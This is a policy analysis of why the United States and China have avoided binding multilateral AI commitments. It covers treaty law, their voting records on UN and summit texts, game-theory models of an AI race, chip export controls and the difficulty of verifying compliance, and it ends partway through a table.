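# Why the United States and China have been reluctant to make binding multilateral AI commitments

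## What binding commitments are and what the two governments have signed

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence and take part in most of the international meetings on how governments should control it. Those meetings multiplied from 2023. Britain hosted the first in a series of AI summits at Bletchley Park, and later ones were held in Paris, New Delhi and other cities. The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain. The UN General Assembly passed its first resolutions on AI. In Geneva, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, continued the talks they had begun in 2014 on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

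The two governments have signed a fair number of the many documents these meetings produced. Yet as of December 2026, no multilateral AI treaty binds either one, mostly because of the kinds of documents they signed.

A binding commitment is an obligation that a state accepts under international law, usually by ratifying a treaty. A political commitment is a public promise, such as a summit declaration, that creates no legal obligation. Either kind can be multilateral, involving many states under common rules, or bilateral, involving two. For example, the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow were bilateral and binding, while the REAIM documents have dozens of endorsers but are not binding. Whether a document is binding depends on whether the states intended to create legal obligations, which drafters usually signal in the wording. Treaties typically say what "parties" "shall"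 do, while declarations list what "participants" "affirm" and "endorse".

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

States must agree to negotiate a treaty before talks can begin, which can take years, and they have not yet done so on autonomous weapons. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining such weapons, which *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) described as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed on language directing them to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official interviewed in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), pointed out that this language omits the word "negotiate" and leaves open the legal status of any future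 instrument.

If negotiations begin, the next step is for the negotiators to adopt a final text. The CCW's 128 parties adopt texts by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement by objecting, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explained. Other forums let a majority decide.

A state then signs the treaty to approve the text and declare an interest in joining. Under most modern treaties, signing does not yet oblige the state to do what the treaty requires. It does create a more limited duty under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Until the state makes clear that it does not intend to join, it must not act in ways that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

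Ratification is the step at which a state agrees to be legally bound, normally after a domestic procedure. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a formal treaty. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides. Many states sign treaties without ratifying them. *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, a United Nations record of votes in late 2025, lists 95 signatories but only 74 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state is a party, so the treaty binds none of them.

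Last, the treaty has to enter into force, usually once enough states have ratified it. Even then, a party can generally withdraw. The same UN record mentions reports that several countries intended to leave the convention against anti-personnel mines.

One AI treaty has been signed but is not yet in force. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, drafted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, an observer at the organisation, helped to draft it and signed on the first day. China took no part in the drafting and has not signed. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists a single ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them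 from Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards those three.

Even if the United States ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention, the treaty would put very little legal restraint on AI weapons, and probably not much on the training of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. According to the Council of Europe, the convention requires parties to assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, document those systems, and give people a way to challenge decisions made with them. But a party need not apply these rules to activities that protect its national security interests, so long as those activities respect international law and democratic processes. The treaty also excludes national defence, as well as research and development, except where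 testing may interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For private companies, a government may apply the treaty's provisions directly or take "other measures" of its own. Washington's failure to ratify is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a treaty that did limit AI weapons or frontier training.

### Texts that create no legal duty

A summit declaration is the simplest case. Governments negotiate a text, usually in the weeks before the meeting, and those that like the result endorse it. The text does not need ratification, and endorsers can later ignore it without legal consequences, though doing so may embarrass them.

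A General Assembly resolution is a recommendation, with narrow exceptions such as the UN's own budget, although it looks more like law because states vote on it and it carries a number. Strong wording doesn't make it binding. In 2025 the Assembly "demanded" that humans keep control over the command and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI, but this placed no legal duty on any state. Resolutions can still be useful. The 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons created a new UN forum for discussing them (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Years of lopsided votes can also help lead to a treaty, which may be one reason governments oppose resolutions that could not bind them.

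A bilateral understanding between leaders can be even looser, and may consist of matching sentences in two separate press statements. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in this way in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Expectations for Donald Trump's meeting with Xi in September 2026 were similarly modest. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) that a formal agreement "may be near impossible", and that it would be enough for the two men to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries.

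A government can reasonably attend a forum, praise its principles and accept no duties. By attending, it can help draft the text and learn what other states want. Endorsing the principles earns some goodwill, and a phrase such as "responsible use" lets each government judge its own conduct. A binding limit removes at least some of that discretion and stays in place when the technology or the government changes. Some governments decline to endorse even non-binding texts. Of the 85 states that attended the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, only 40 had endorsed its closing document three weeks later, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The commentary treats endorsement of a non-binding text as a measure of support for limits on military AI. That seems fair, though a state can also decline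 because it dislikes the hosts or wants the discussion to take place elsewhere.

### What each government has accepted since 2023

The table lists the main instruments by date. Vote totals are listed as for, against and abstaining. The First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, votes on drafts before the full Assembly does.

| Date | Instrument | United States | China | Legal status |
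|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | REAIM "Call to Action", The Hague | Endorsed | Endorsed | Political |
| Feb 2023 | Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy | Launched it | Not endorsed | Political |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed | Political |
| Nov 2023 | First Committee vote on autonomous weapons (164–5–8) | Neither opposed nor abstained | Abstained | Draft recommendation |
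| Mar 2024 | General Assembly's first AI resolution | Led it | Joined consensus | Recommendation |
| Jul 2024 | General Assembly resolution on building AI capacity | Joined consensus | Led it | Recommendation |
| Sep 2024 | Council of Europe AI convention | Signed, not ratified | Not signed | Binding on parties once in force; not in force |
| Sep 2024 | REAIM "Blueprint for Action", Seoul | Endorsed | Not endorsed | Political |
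| Dec 2024 | General Assembly vote on autonomous weapons (166–3–15) | Did not oppose | Did not oppose | Recommendation |
| Feb 2025 | Paris summit statement | Declined | Endorsed | Political |
| Dec 2025 | General Assembly vote on autonomous weapons (164–6–7) | Against | Abstained | Recommendation |
| Dec 2025 | General Assembly vote on military AI (167–5–5) | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained | Recommendation |
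| Dec 2025 | General Assembly vote on AI in nuclear command (118–9–44) | Against | Abstained | Recommendation |
| Feb 2026 | REAIM "Pathways to Action", A Coruña | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | Political |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed | Political |
| 2026 | Trump–Xi understandings | Took part | Took part | Bilateral, political |
| Nov 2026 | CCW decision to "elaborate" an instrument | Did not block | Did not block | Mandate for talks |

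The two governments have sometimes endorsed the same broad principles. Both signed a modest text in The Hague in 2023, though China recommended working through the UN and the United States proposed its own framework (Reuters, *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*). Both accepted the UN General Assembly's first AI resolution, adopted by consensus on 21 March 2024 (王, 2026, *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议*). In July 2024, the United States also joined the consensus on China's resolution.

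More often the two governments take different positions, and which of them is more willing to commit has changed. Up to the end of 2024, under Biden, the United States was usually the more willing of the two on military AI. By November 2023, 45 countries had endorsed its political declaration, with China "notably absent", according to the South China Morning Post. The United States also backed the Seoul document, which China did not. In the First Committee's 2023 vote on autonomous weapons, China abstained, according to the United Nations, while the United States neither opposed the measure nor abstained. Neither country was among the three that opposed the following year's resolution, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*.

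Trump returned to office in January 2025, and by the end of that year the United States had voted against all three resolutions on AI and weapons. Russia joined it in opposing two of them, which *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) called "notable opposition". China's votes hardly changed. It again abstained on autonomous weapons, and it neither voted against nor abstained on the general resolution on military AI, which only arranged informal exchanges in Geneva. As of February 2026, neither government was among the 45 endorsers listed in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

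The Trump administration does accept some multilateral texts, though. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration in the same month that it stayed out of the A Coruña one. China had already declined the Seoul document while Biden was in office, so the change of US president does not explain its reluctance.

The vote on nuclear command is perhaps the most telling row. Only a year after Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the United States voted against an Assembly resolution on a closely related point. China must have abstained, because RSIS observed that every nuclear-armed state either voted no or abstained, and China was not among the nine that voted no. The resolution went further than the leaders' statement by covering whole command and communications systems and looking ahead to the elimination of nuclear weapons, so declining to support it does not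 flatly contradict that statement. Still, the votes are hard to read as indifference to the danger, since both governments had said they accepted the principle but did not vote for it when other states had written the terms.

### The explanations to be separated

One possible cause is the fear of falling behind. A government may refuse a limit that it expects to set it back more than its rival, even if the limit would make both safer. Trump has argued that regulating AI could let China overtake the United States, and has said repeatedly that the leading nation "wins". If this fear is the main cause, the two governments will probably resist limits most where they see a decisive advantage at stake, even when compliance would be easy to check.

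Difficulty in verifying compliance would produce a different pattern of commitments. A government that holds back mainly because it fears its rival would cheat should accept obligations whose violations are easy to detect and refuse the rest.

A more procedural explanation is that treaties fail because of the consensus rule, which lets one objector stop them and lets a reluctant state stay quiet while another does the blocking. Votes in the UN General Assembly are a partial test of this, since no state has a veto there. In 2025 the United States still voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons, and China abstained. The consensus rule may well explain why the Geneva talks produce so little, but it can't fully explain either government's position.

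If the two governments were rivals over authorship, their support for a text would depend on who drafted it. China's absence from the American declaration fits that pattern. The two resolutions of 2024 don't, because each government accepted the other's text, although those texts required very little of anyone. That goodwill had weakened by November 2026, when a UN committee approved a draft on civilian AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over the objections of the United States and the European Union, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported.

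If domestic politics drives a country's position on AI commitments, that position should shift after a change of government, and the American record between 2024 and 2025 looks a lot like that. It is less clear what the Chinese equivalent would be.

The lack of a treaty may also simply reflect how slowly treaties are negotiated. "Diplomats are very slow," Brazil's ambassador Frederico Meyer said at the Geneva talks in November, ABC News reported. The Council of Europe convention is the only binding AI agreement opened for signature so far, so neither government has yet had a finished treaty on AI weapons or frontier models to refuse. Evidence of their reluctance has to come from earlier disputes over whether to negotiate and what wording to use.

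## Why each government fears losing ground by accepting limits

A government may want both sides to hold back but still refuse a limit, because it might be the only one to comply. Scholars of international relations studied this problem with navies and nuclear weapons long before AI. Most discussion of a US-China "AI race" draws on their work but often omits their explanations of when rivals cooperate.

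### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes to be safer make its rival less safe and prompt it to respond. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) contrasted this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone but burglars. A navy large enough to protect Britain's shipping lanes could also raid foreign coasts and cut off foreign colonies, so it threatened Germany whether or not Britain meant any harm. No world government exists to enforce promises, so each state has to prepare for what the other could do.

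Jervis argued that leaders make this worse when they don't see their own part in it. A government that knows its arms are defensive tends to assume that its rival knows this too, and takes the rival's objections as proof of aggressive plans. In 1949 US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told senators that any nation claiming the NATO treaty was aimed at it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them.

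Leaders can also overlook the option of cooperating. Jervis cited a 1903 British army memo about railways near the Persian-Afghan border. The memo compared what would happen if Britain alone built one, if Russia alone did, and if both did, and it favoured building. It never mentioned that neither might build.

### The choice in numbers

Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing ahead on AI and restraining themselves. The payoffs below are invented, and the American payoff comes first in each pair.

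| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China restrains itself, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by restraining itself. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining itself. Racing is better whatever China does, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, although both could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise of restraint doesn't solve it, because each side would still gain by breaking the promise.

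The outlook improves if the two sides face the same choice again and again, with no known last round. Each can then restrain itself for as long as the other does, and threaten to race forever after a single violation. Let *w* be the weight a government puts on the future, meaning the value today of one point in the next round, between 0 and 1. Permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − *w*). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Restraint is at least as good as cheating if

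*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

So each government has to value the next round at least half as much as the present one. This assumes each side notices cheating within one round. Slower detection raises the threshold.

Both governments may put too little weight on later rounds of AI competition. One reason, which Jervis raised about states in general, is that leaders cannot bind their successors. The American votes of 2024 and 2025 show how quickly a position can change. Another is the belief that the first country to build a sufficiently powerful AI would gain a permanent advantage, leaving no later round in which to punish it. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that on 13 September 2026, in Ireland, Trump repeated his claim that the leading nation "wins". Taken literally, this means the competition has only one round.

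Many people who want limits on AI think that a race could end in disaster for everyone, for instance because humans lose control of the technology. To represent this, subtract 3 from every outcome in which anyone races:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

Mutual restraint is now stable, because a side that breaks it drops from 3 to 2. But mutual racing is also stable, because a side that stops while the other continues drops from −2 to −3. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who all eat well if they trap a stag together but lose it if one runs off after a rabbit.

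In a stag hunt, each side's best choice depends on how much it trusts the other to restrain itself. If *p* is the chance that the other side does so, restraint is worth 6*p* − 3 on average and racing is worth 4*p* − 2, so restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above one half.

This works only if both sides believe in the disaster. If Beijing believes in it and Washington doesn't, Washington still acts on the first table, where racing is its best choice whatever Beijing does. Beijing expects Washington to race and races too, since −2 is better than −3. Trump has sounded as if he doesn't believe in the disaster. He said in Ireland that people were raising "things that won't happen", and two weeks later he compared warnings about AI to other supposed hoaxes, as *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reported. He did allow in Ireland that some guardrails were possible, and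 he argued that winning would itself help with the risks.

### What concern about the gap does to the numbers

The discussion so far has assumed that each side cares only about its own score. Realists, who see international politics mainly as a contest for power and survival, think governments also care about relative gains, or what a state gains compared with its rival. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) defended realism against liberal institutionalists, who held that international institutions can help self-interested states cooperate. He argued that they had misunderstood why the absence of a world government discourages cooperation. Five years later, in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated how often relative gains matter. In Powell's and Snidal's models, that depended on circumstances. Grieco thought Snidal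 had assumed the realist argument away instead of answering it.

To add this concern to the example, suppose each side values a point of lead over its rival as much as a point of its own. In the first table, racing alone is then worth 10 (5 points plus a lead of 5), and restraining alone is worth −5. The other two outcomes don't change, because neither side is ahead. The weight each side must place on the future to sustain restraint rises from 0.5 to (10 − 3)/(10 − 1), or about 0.78.

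The effect on the second table is more worrying. Racing alone there was worth 2, which made it less attractive than mutual restraint. Adding the lead of 5 raises its value to 7, which turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Even a much weaker concern about the lead would have this effect, because racing alone beats mutual restraint once each side values a point of lead at more than a fifth of a point of its own payoff. If the disaster took away 10 points instead of 3, mutual restraint would hold until each side valued a point of lead at 1.6 points of its own payoff.

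None of this shows that governments care about the gap. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, a 2024 critique of the debate, observed that liberals cannot use a simple repeated game to dismiss the realist worry. The modeller decides whether to include that worry in the game. Evidence that the two governments care about the gap has to come from what they say and do.

### A model of racing on safety

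In the tables, racing is a yes-or-no choice, but an AI developer can also decide how many precautions to skip. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of that decision in *Racing to the Precipice*.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's chosen safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

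A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), capped at 1 (complete safety). With two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 1, each team chooses 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity in the two-team case reduces the chance of disaster to zero. A higher μ also lowers the risk, because raw capability counts for more and a team gains less by skipping precautions.

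Knowledge of capabilities tends to make the race more dangerous. In the same two-team example with full enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 67% whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, as does a leader who can see a rival close behind. Disclosures meant to build trust for arms control may therefore add to the danger by revealing how close the race is. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged, however, that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to about 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know everyone's.

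When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This gives some support to a common American argument, that the United States can be cautious only if it has a lead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a version of this argument in September 2026. He called for a slowdown in AI development but also wanted Washington to slow China's progress, partly by keeping its restrictions on chip sales, ABC News reported. But the safety level also depends on enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. Raising the lead to 0.4 would increase safety to 0.67, but if the methods used to raise the lead also pushed enmity up to 0.8, safety would stay at 0.5.

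These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has one winner, no governments and no second round, and it assumes that safety precautions always slow development. That last assumption is doubtful for some applications, since an army has little use for an AI system it can't rely on. The model does show fairly well that a competitor can be fully aware of the danger and still cut precautions. Based on the model, Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust, sharing technology and merging rival projects.

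### Why the leader and the follower both object

Trump has rejected combining AI efforts with China because the United States is ahead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said on 26 September 2026, two days after hosting Xi in the Oval Office, according to Reuters' *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI* (2026). He added that "they" wanted to stop American progress. In Reuters' account, "they" seems to mean the Chinese, but in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* the remark follows a complaint about people who want to put the brakes on AI. Three days later, he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American AI companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

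Neither of these reasons concerns cheating. Trump's objection would apply even to a perfectly verified limit if it made the United States lose its lead. That fits the fear of losing ground better than it fits the other explanations.

A large lead is a less obvious reason to refuse. Jervis argued that a state that would survive being cheated can risk waiting to see what its rival does. Some opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb reasoned this way. They thought the American margin of safety was large enough to keep the country out of danger even if the Soviet Union moved ahead for a time. Supporters replied that if the Soviets got the bomb first, catastrophe was "all but certain". If the United States really leads China "by a lot", it should be able to risk a limited agreement more easily than a country that is barely ahead. Trump draws the opposite conclusion, which makes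 sense if he thinks the lead is fragile or the winner will gain a permanent prize.

Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Beijing committee, wrote a commentary on why neither government had signed the closing declaration of the A Coruña summit on military AI in February 2026. According to Geopolitechs' English summary, *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, Jin argued that the text relied on vague principles such as "responsible use" and did nothing to offset the advantages of countries that had moved early, so existing rules could entrench Western dominance. Jin also argued that China was catching up quickly in military AI and needed room to develop and deploy its own systems.

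Jin's article is commentary, so it is weaker evidence of official policy than a government statement would be. In the official account of the summit, Li Chijiang, the head of the Chinese delegation, made a different case. Li urged countries to abandon "the obsession with absolute military advantage" and said that China would not engage in an AI arms race. Li also said that China would continue to bring AI into its armed forces. A declaration without legal force can't lock in anyone's lead, so Jin's argument would apply better to a treaty that might grow out of the declaration.

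Jin also attributed the American refusal to Washington's fear that international rules would erode its head start. The same article therefore describes rules as both preserving and eroding the American lead. Both can be true, because the effect depends on the rule. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute, the chips and processing capacity used to train and run AI models, and China has 60. A freeze at current levels would preserve the gap of 40, giving China reason to refuse. A common ceiling of 100 would let China catch up while the United States stood still, which Washington would dislike. If both could grow by the same percentage each year, the gap in units would widen. Somewhere in between, there may be a limit that leaves neither side worse off relative to the other. To find it, the two governments would have to agree on how far apart they are and how fast the gap is changing.

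### Chip export controls

The United States can already slow China without limiting itself, by restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips, which developers need in large numbers to train frontier models. The Biden administration began the current controls in October 2022, and Trump has kept them in a modified form. They are one of the clearer signs that concern for the American lead predates the present administration.

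A Chinese company can get around a ban on imports by renting chips in a third country and using them over the internet. In November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explained that it requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. It also requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. The stated reason was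 the risk that chips sent to those countries would end up elsewhere.

US export controls allow some chip sales to China. In May, The Next Web (2026) described Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, as earning revenue there from controlled volumes of sales. It said the export regime was "implicitly trying to slow down" Huawei's competing Ascend chips. China can also apply pressure. Its controls on rare earths, imposed in retaliation for American tariffs, were still hurting Western makers of magnets and motors.

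Export controls appeal to the leader more than a treaty does because they restrain the rival without requiring its consent, and they leave the leader free to carry on. They are an attempt to get the payoff of 5 in the table. They also make a treaty less attractive to Washington, which might have to relax them to get a deal.

Beijing has reacted much as Jervis would have predicted. Washington says the controls protect sensitive technology, while Chinese officials see an attempt to hold China back. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi objected to the "overstretching" of national security (Ng and Chan, 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*). ABC News reported that China had accused the United States of trying to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", after Washington accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems.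 Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had also written that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation, but his plan is hard to present as neutral when it would also keep chips from China.

A treaty limiting compute would look to Beijing like a multilateral version of the chip export controls Washington already imposes alone. China would probably ask for those controls to end before agreeing to a treaty, and Washington would then worry that China was using safety talks to get chips.

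The controls may not preserve the lead either. In May, Cao and Ji (2026) wrote in *China’s AI ascent leaves Trump a stark choice* that China's rapid progress raised questions about the limits of containment. The controls would make both governments less safe if the loss of trust outweighed the time gained, but that is hard to judge without knowing how fast China would have advanced without them.

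### Whether China is racing

All of this assumes that both governments want to win the same race, which is doubtful. American companies are trying to build the most advanced AI with advanced chips and vast data centres, while China is pursuing wide adoption of cheaper, open-source models, according to ABC News. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at its Shanghai conference in July. A Chinese viewpoint published in English by East View Press also emphasised open models and help for poorer countries, and listed practical uses such as a translation system for earthquake relief in Myanmar.

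If the Chinese government cares mostly about using AI in the economy, a limit on training the very largest models would do it relatively little harm, and might even help it by holding back the Americans most. The first payoff table would then be wrong for China, whose reward for racing alone towards superintelligence would be well below 5. The race could still continue if the American government mistakenly expected China to race, because it would then race too, and China would have to decide whether it could safely stay out.

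China's present focus on cheap and widely used models may partly be a result of the chip controls. A country that can't buy enough advanced chips to lead at the frontier has good reason to concentrate on such models, and it might behave differently if it had the chips. Seeking wide adoption is also a form of competition. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that the United States needed more open-source models to counter China, according to ABC News. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* noted that the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to promote American AI worldwide. Washington may therefore be the one worried about falling behind on adoption.

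China's interest in everyday economic uses of AI does little to explain its reluctance to limit autonomous weapons. A country can put economic growth first in its civilian policy and still refuse limits on weapons, and Li described the military use of AI as a major trend worldwide in the summit statement.

The size of the gap is just as contested. Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was leading "by a lot". Asia Times reported that, before the summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Both sides had political reasons for their claims, and neither claim is a measurement. ABC News described major advances by Chinese models and their growing use by American companies, despite the chip restrictions. This suggests the gap is at least small enough for Chinese models to compete commercially.

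If the gap is small, Trump's fear is more reasonable, because the United States could lose its lead by pausing alone, even briefly. A mutual limit would also be fairer, because neither side would have much of an advantage to lock in. If the gap is large, the United States would have more room for caution, but China would have more reason to reject a freeze. Better estimates of the gap would therefore help the two governments design a limit, but would not be enough to determine whether they should cooperate.

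Official statements are of limited use in judging China's intentions, because Beijing would deny being in a race whether or not it was in one. Some influential Chinese figures do want to talk. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence forum in Beijing in September that there was a growing need for cooperation on AI, according to ABC News. In June the Communist Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, warned against an "AI Iron Curtain" and called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States, as Tian reported in the South China Morning Post. An offer to limit China's own largest training runs, and to let outsiders check, would be much stronger evidence that China is not racing, because it would put Beijing at a disadvantage if it were.

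## Why compliance with AI limits is hard to verify

To verify that a rival is keeping to a limit on its largest training runs, a government would need people or instruments inside the rival's data centres. That access would probably also reveal a good deal of other information. The risk of exposing secrets in this way may have prevented more treaties than the difficulty of catching cheats.

### What inspectors see besides violations

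Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could often reach much the same balance of power by agreeing to spend less. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, tried to explain why they seldom do. They thought the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, was incomplete, because a state can prove that it is keeping a limit by letting the other side inspect anywhere it wants.

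Inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal with inspections therefore works only if inspectors are likely enough to catch cheating to deter it, and the inspecting state doesn't learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. Sometimes even the least inspection that would deter cheating reveals too much, so no deal is possible, although both sides would be better off with one.

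In the model, two rivals could always reach a deal if inspections revealed nothing except violations. However tempting it was to cheat, they could add inspections until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on three rivalries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because spies could easily detect a ship that took years to build. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors, because a factory making civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Britain refused inspectors, partly because they would have seen how far its stocks of war material had run down. In the Cold War, the superpowers accepted missile inspections in 1987 only after American negotiators had narrowed them to protect other secrets.

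The third case is Iraq in the 1990s, where Saddam Hussein's government obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the office that both guarded him and hid his weapons programmes. He had reason to worry, since the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons that Iraq no longer had.

These rivalries account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. But Coe and Vaynman chose these cases, so they don't show how often the trade-off decides the outcome in general.

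The model treats arms as a pure cost, so both sides save money by stopping. This assumption fits AI badly, because a company that gives up a large training run also gives up products it could have sold. Coe and Vaynman noticed a similar problem with aircraft and tanks. A ban on all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, would have been easy to check but ruinous for the great powers' economies, and the model leaves such deals out. Even inspections that revealed no secrets might therefore not be enough to produce an AI treaty.

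### How late detection weakens restraint

In the repeated game described earlier, restraint held if each government put a weight *w* of at least 0.5 on the next round. That assumed each side noticed cheating within one round. Suppose instead that cheating stays hidden for *k* rounds. The cheater then gets 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in every later one, which is worth (5 − 4*w*ᵏ)/(1 − *w*). Permanent restraint is still worth 3/(1 − *w*), so it is at least as good as cheating if

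*w*ᵏ ≥ 0.5.

The table's right-hand column shows the same calculation for governments that value each point of lead over their rival as much as each point of their own.

| Rounds before detection | Weight needed on the next round | Weight needed if the lead also counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

Two governments that could both keep to limits if cheating were detected quickly may fail to do so if detection is slow, even if neither becomes more hostile. This is a particular worry with AI because a few months of hidden training may be enough to produce a better model, which the cheater keeps after the rival finds out.

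Inspections usually offer a chance of detection each round instead of a fixed delay. If that chance is *q*, restraint holds when *w* is at least 1/(1 + *q*). A government with a weight of 0.8 will keep the deal if inspectors have at least a 25% chance of catching it cheating each round. If that government also believes any inspection with more than a 15% chance of detection would reveal too many secrets, Coe and Vaynman's two conditions conflict and there is no deal. A better instrument could catch more cheating without revealing more secrets.

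Detection also deters violations only if governments respond to them, which no sensor can ensure. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank sceptical of arms control, argued that Washington is usually reluctant to act on an opponent's violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If a government responds to only half of the violations it finds, the 25% chance of detection deters no better than a 12.5% chance with a certain response, and the weight needed rises from 0.8 to 0.89.

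### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Most technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argued that two features of a technology affect arms control. The first is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, judging by what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it. Inspectors need more access when the uses are hard to tell apart. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy rely on the technology, because each inspection exposes more of both when that reliance is widespread.

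Vaynman and Volpe listed all 24 technologies that modern states have used as weapons or weapons platforms. Some changed character over time, so they split these by period and got 29 episodes. They graded each episode high or low on both tests and compared the grades with what states had agreed, or failed to agree, using treaty texts and declassified records.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
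| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 episodes, both with agreements | 16 episodes, all with agreements, 3 of them imposed on defeated powers |
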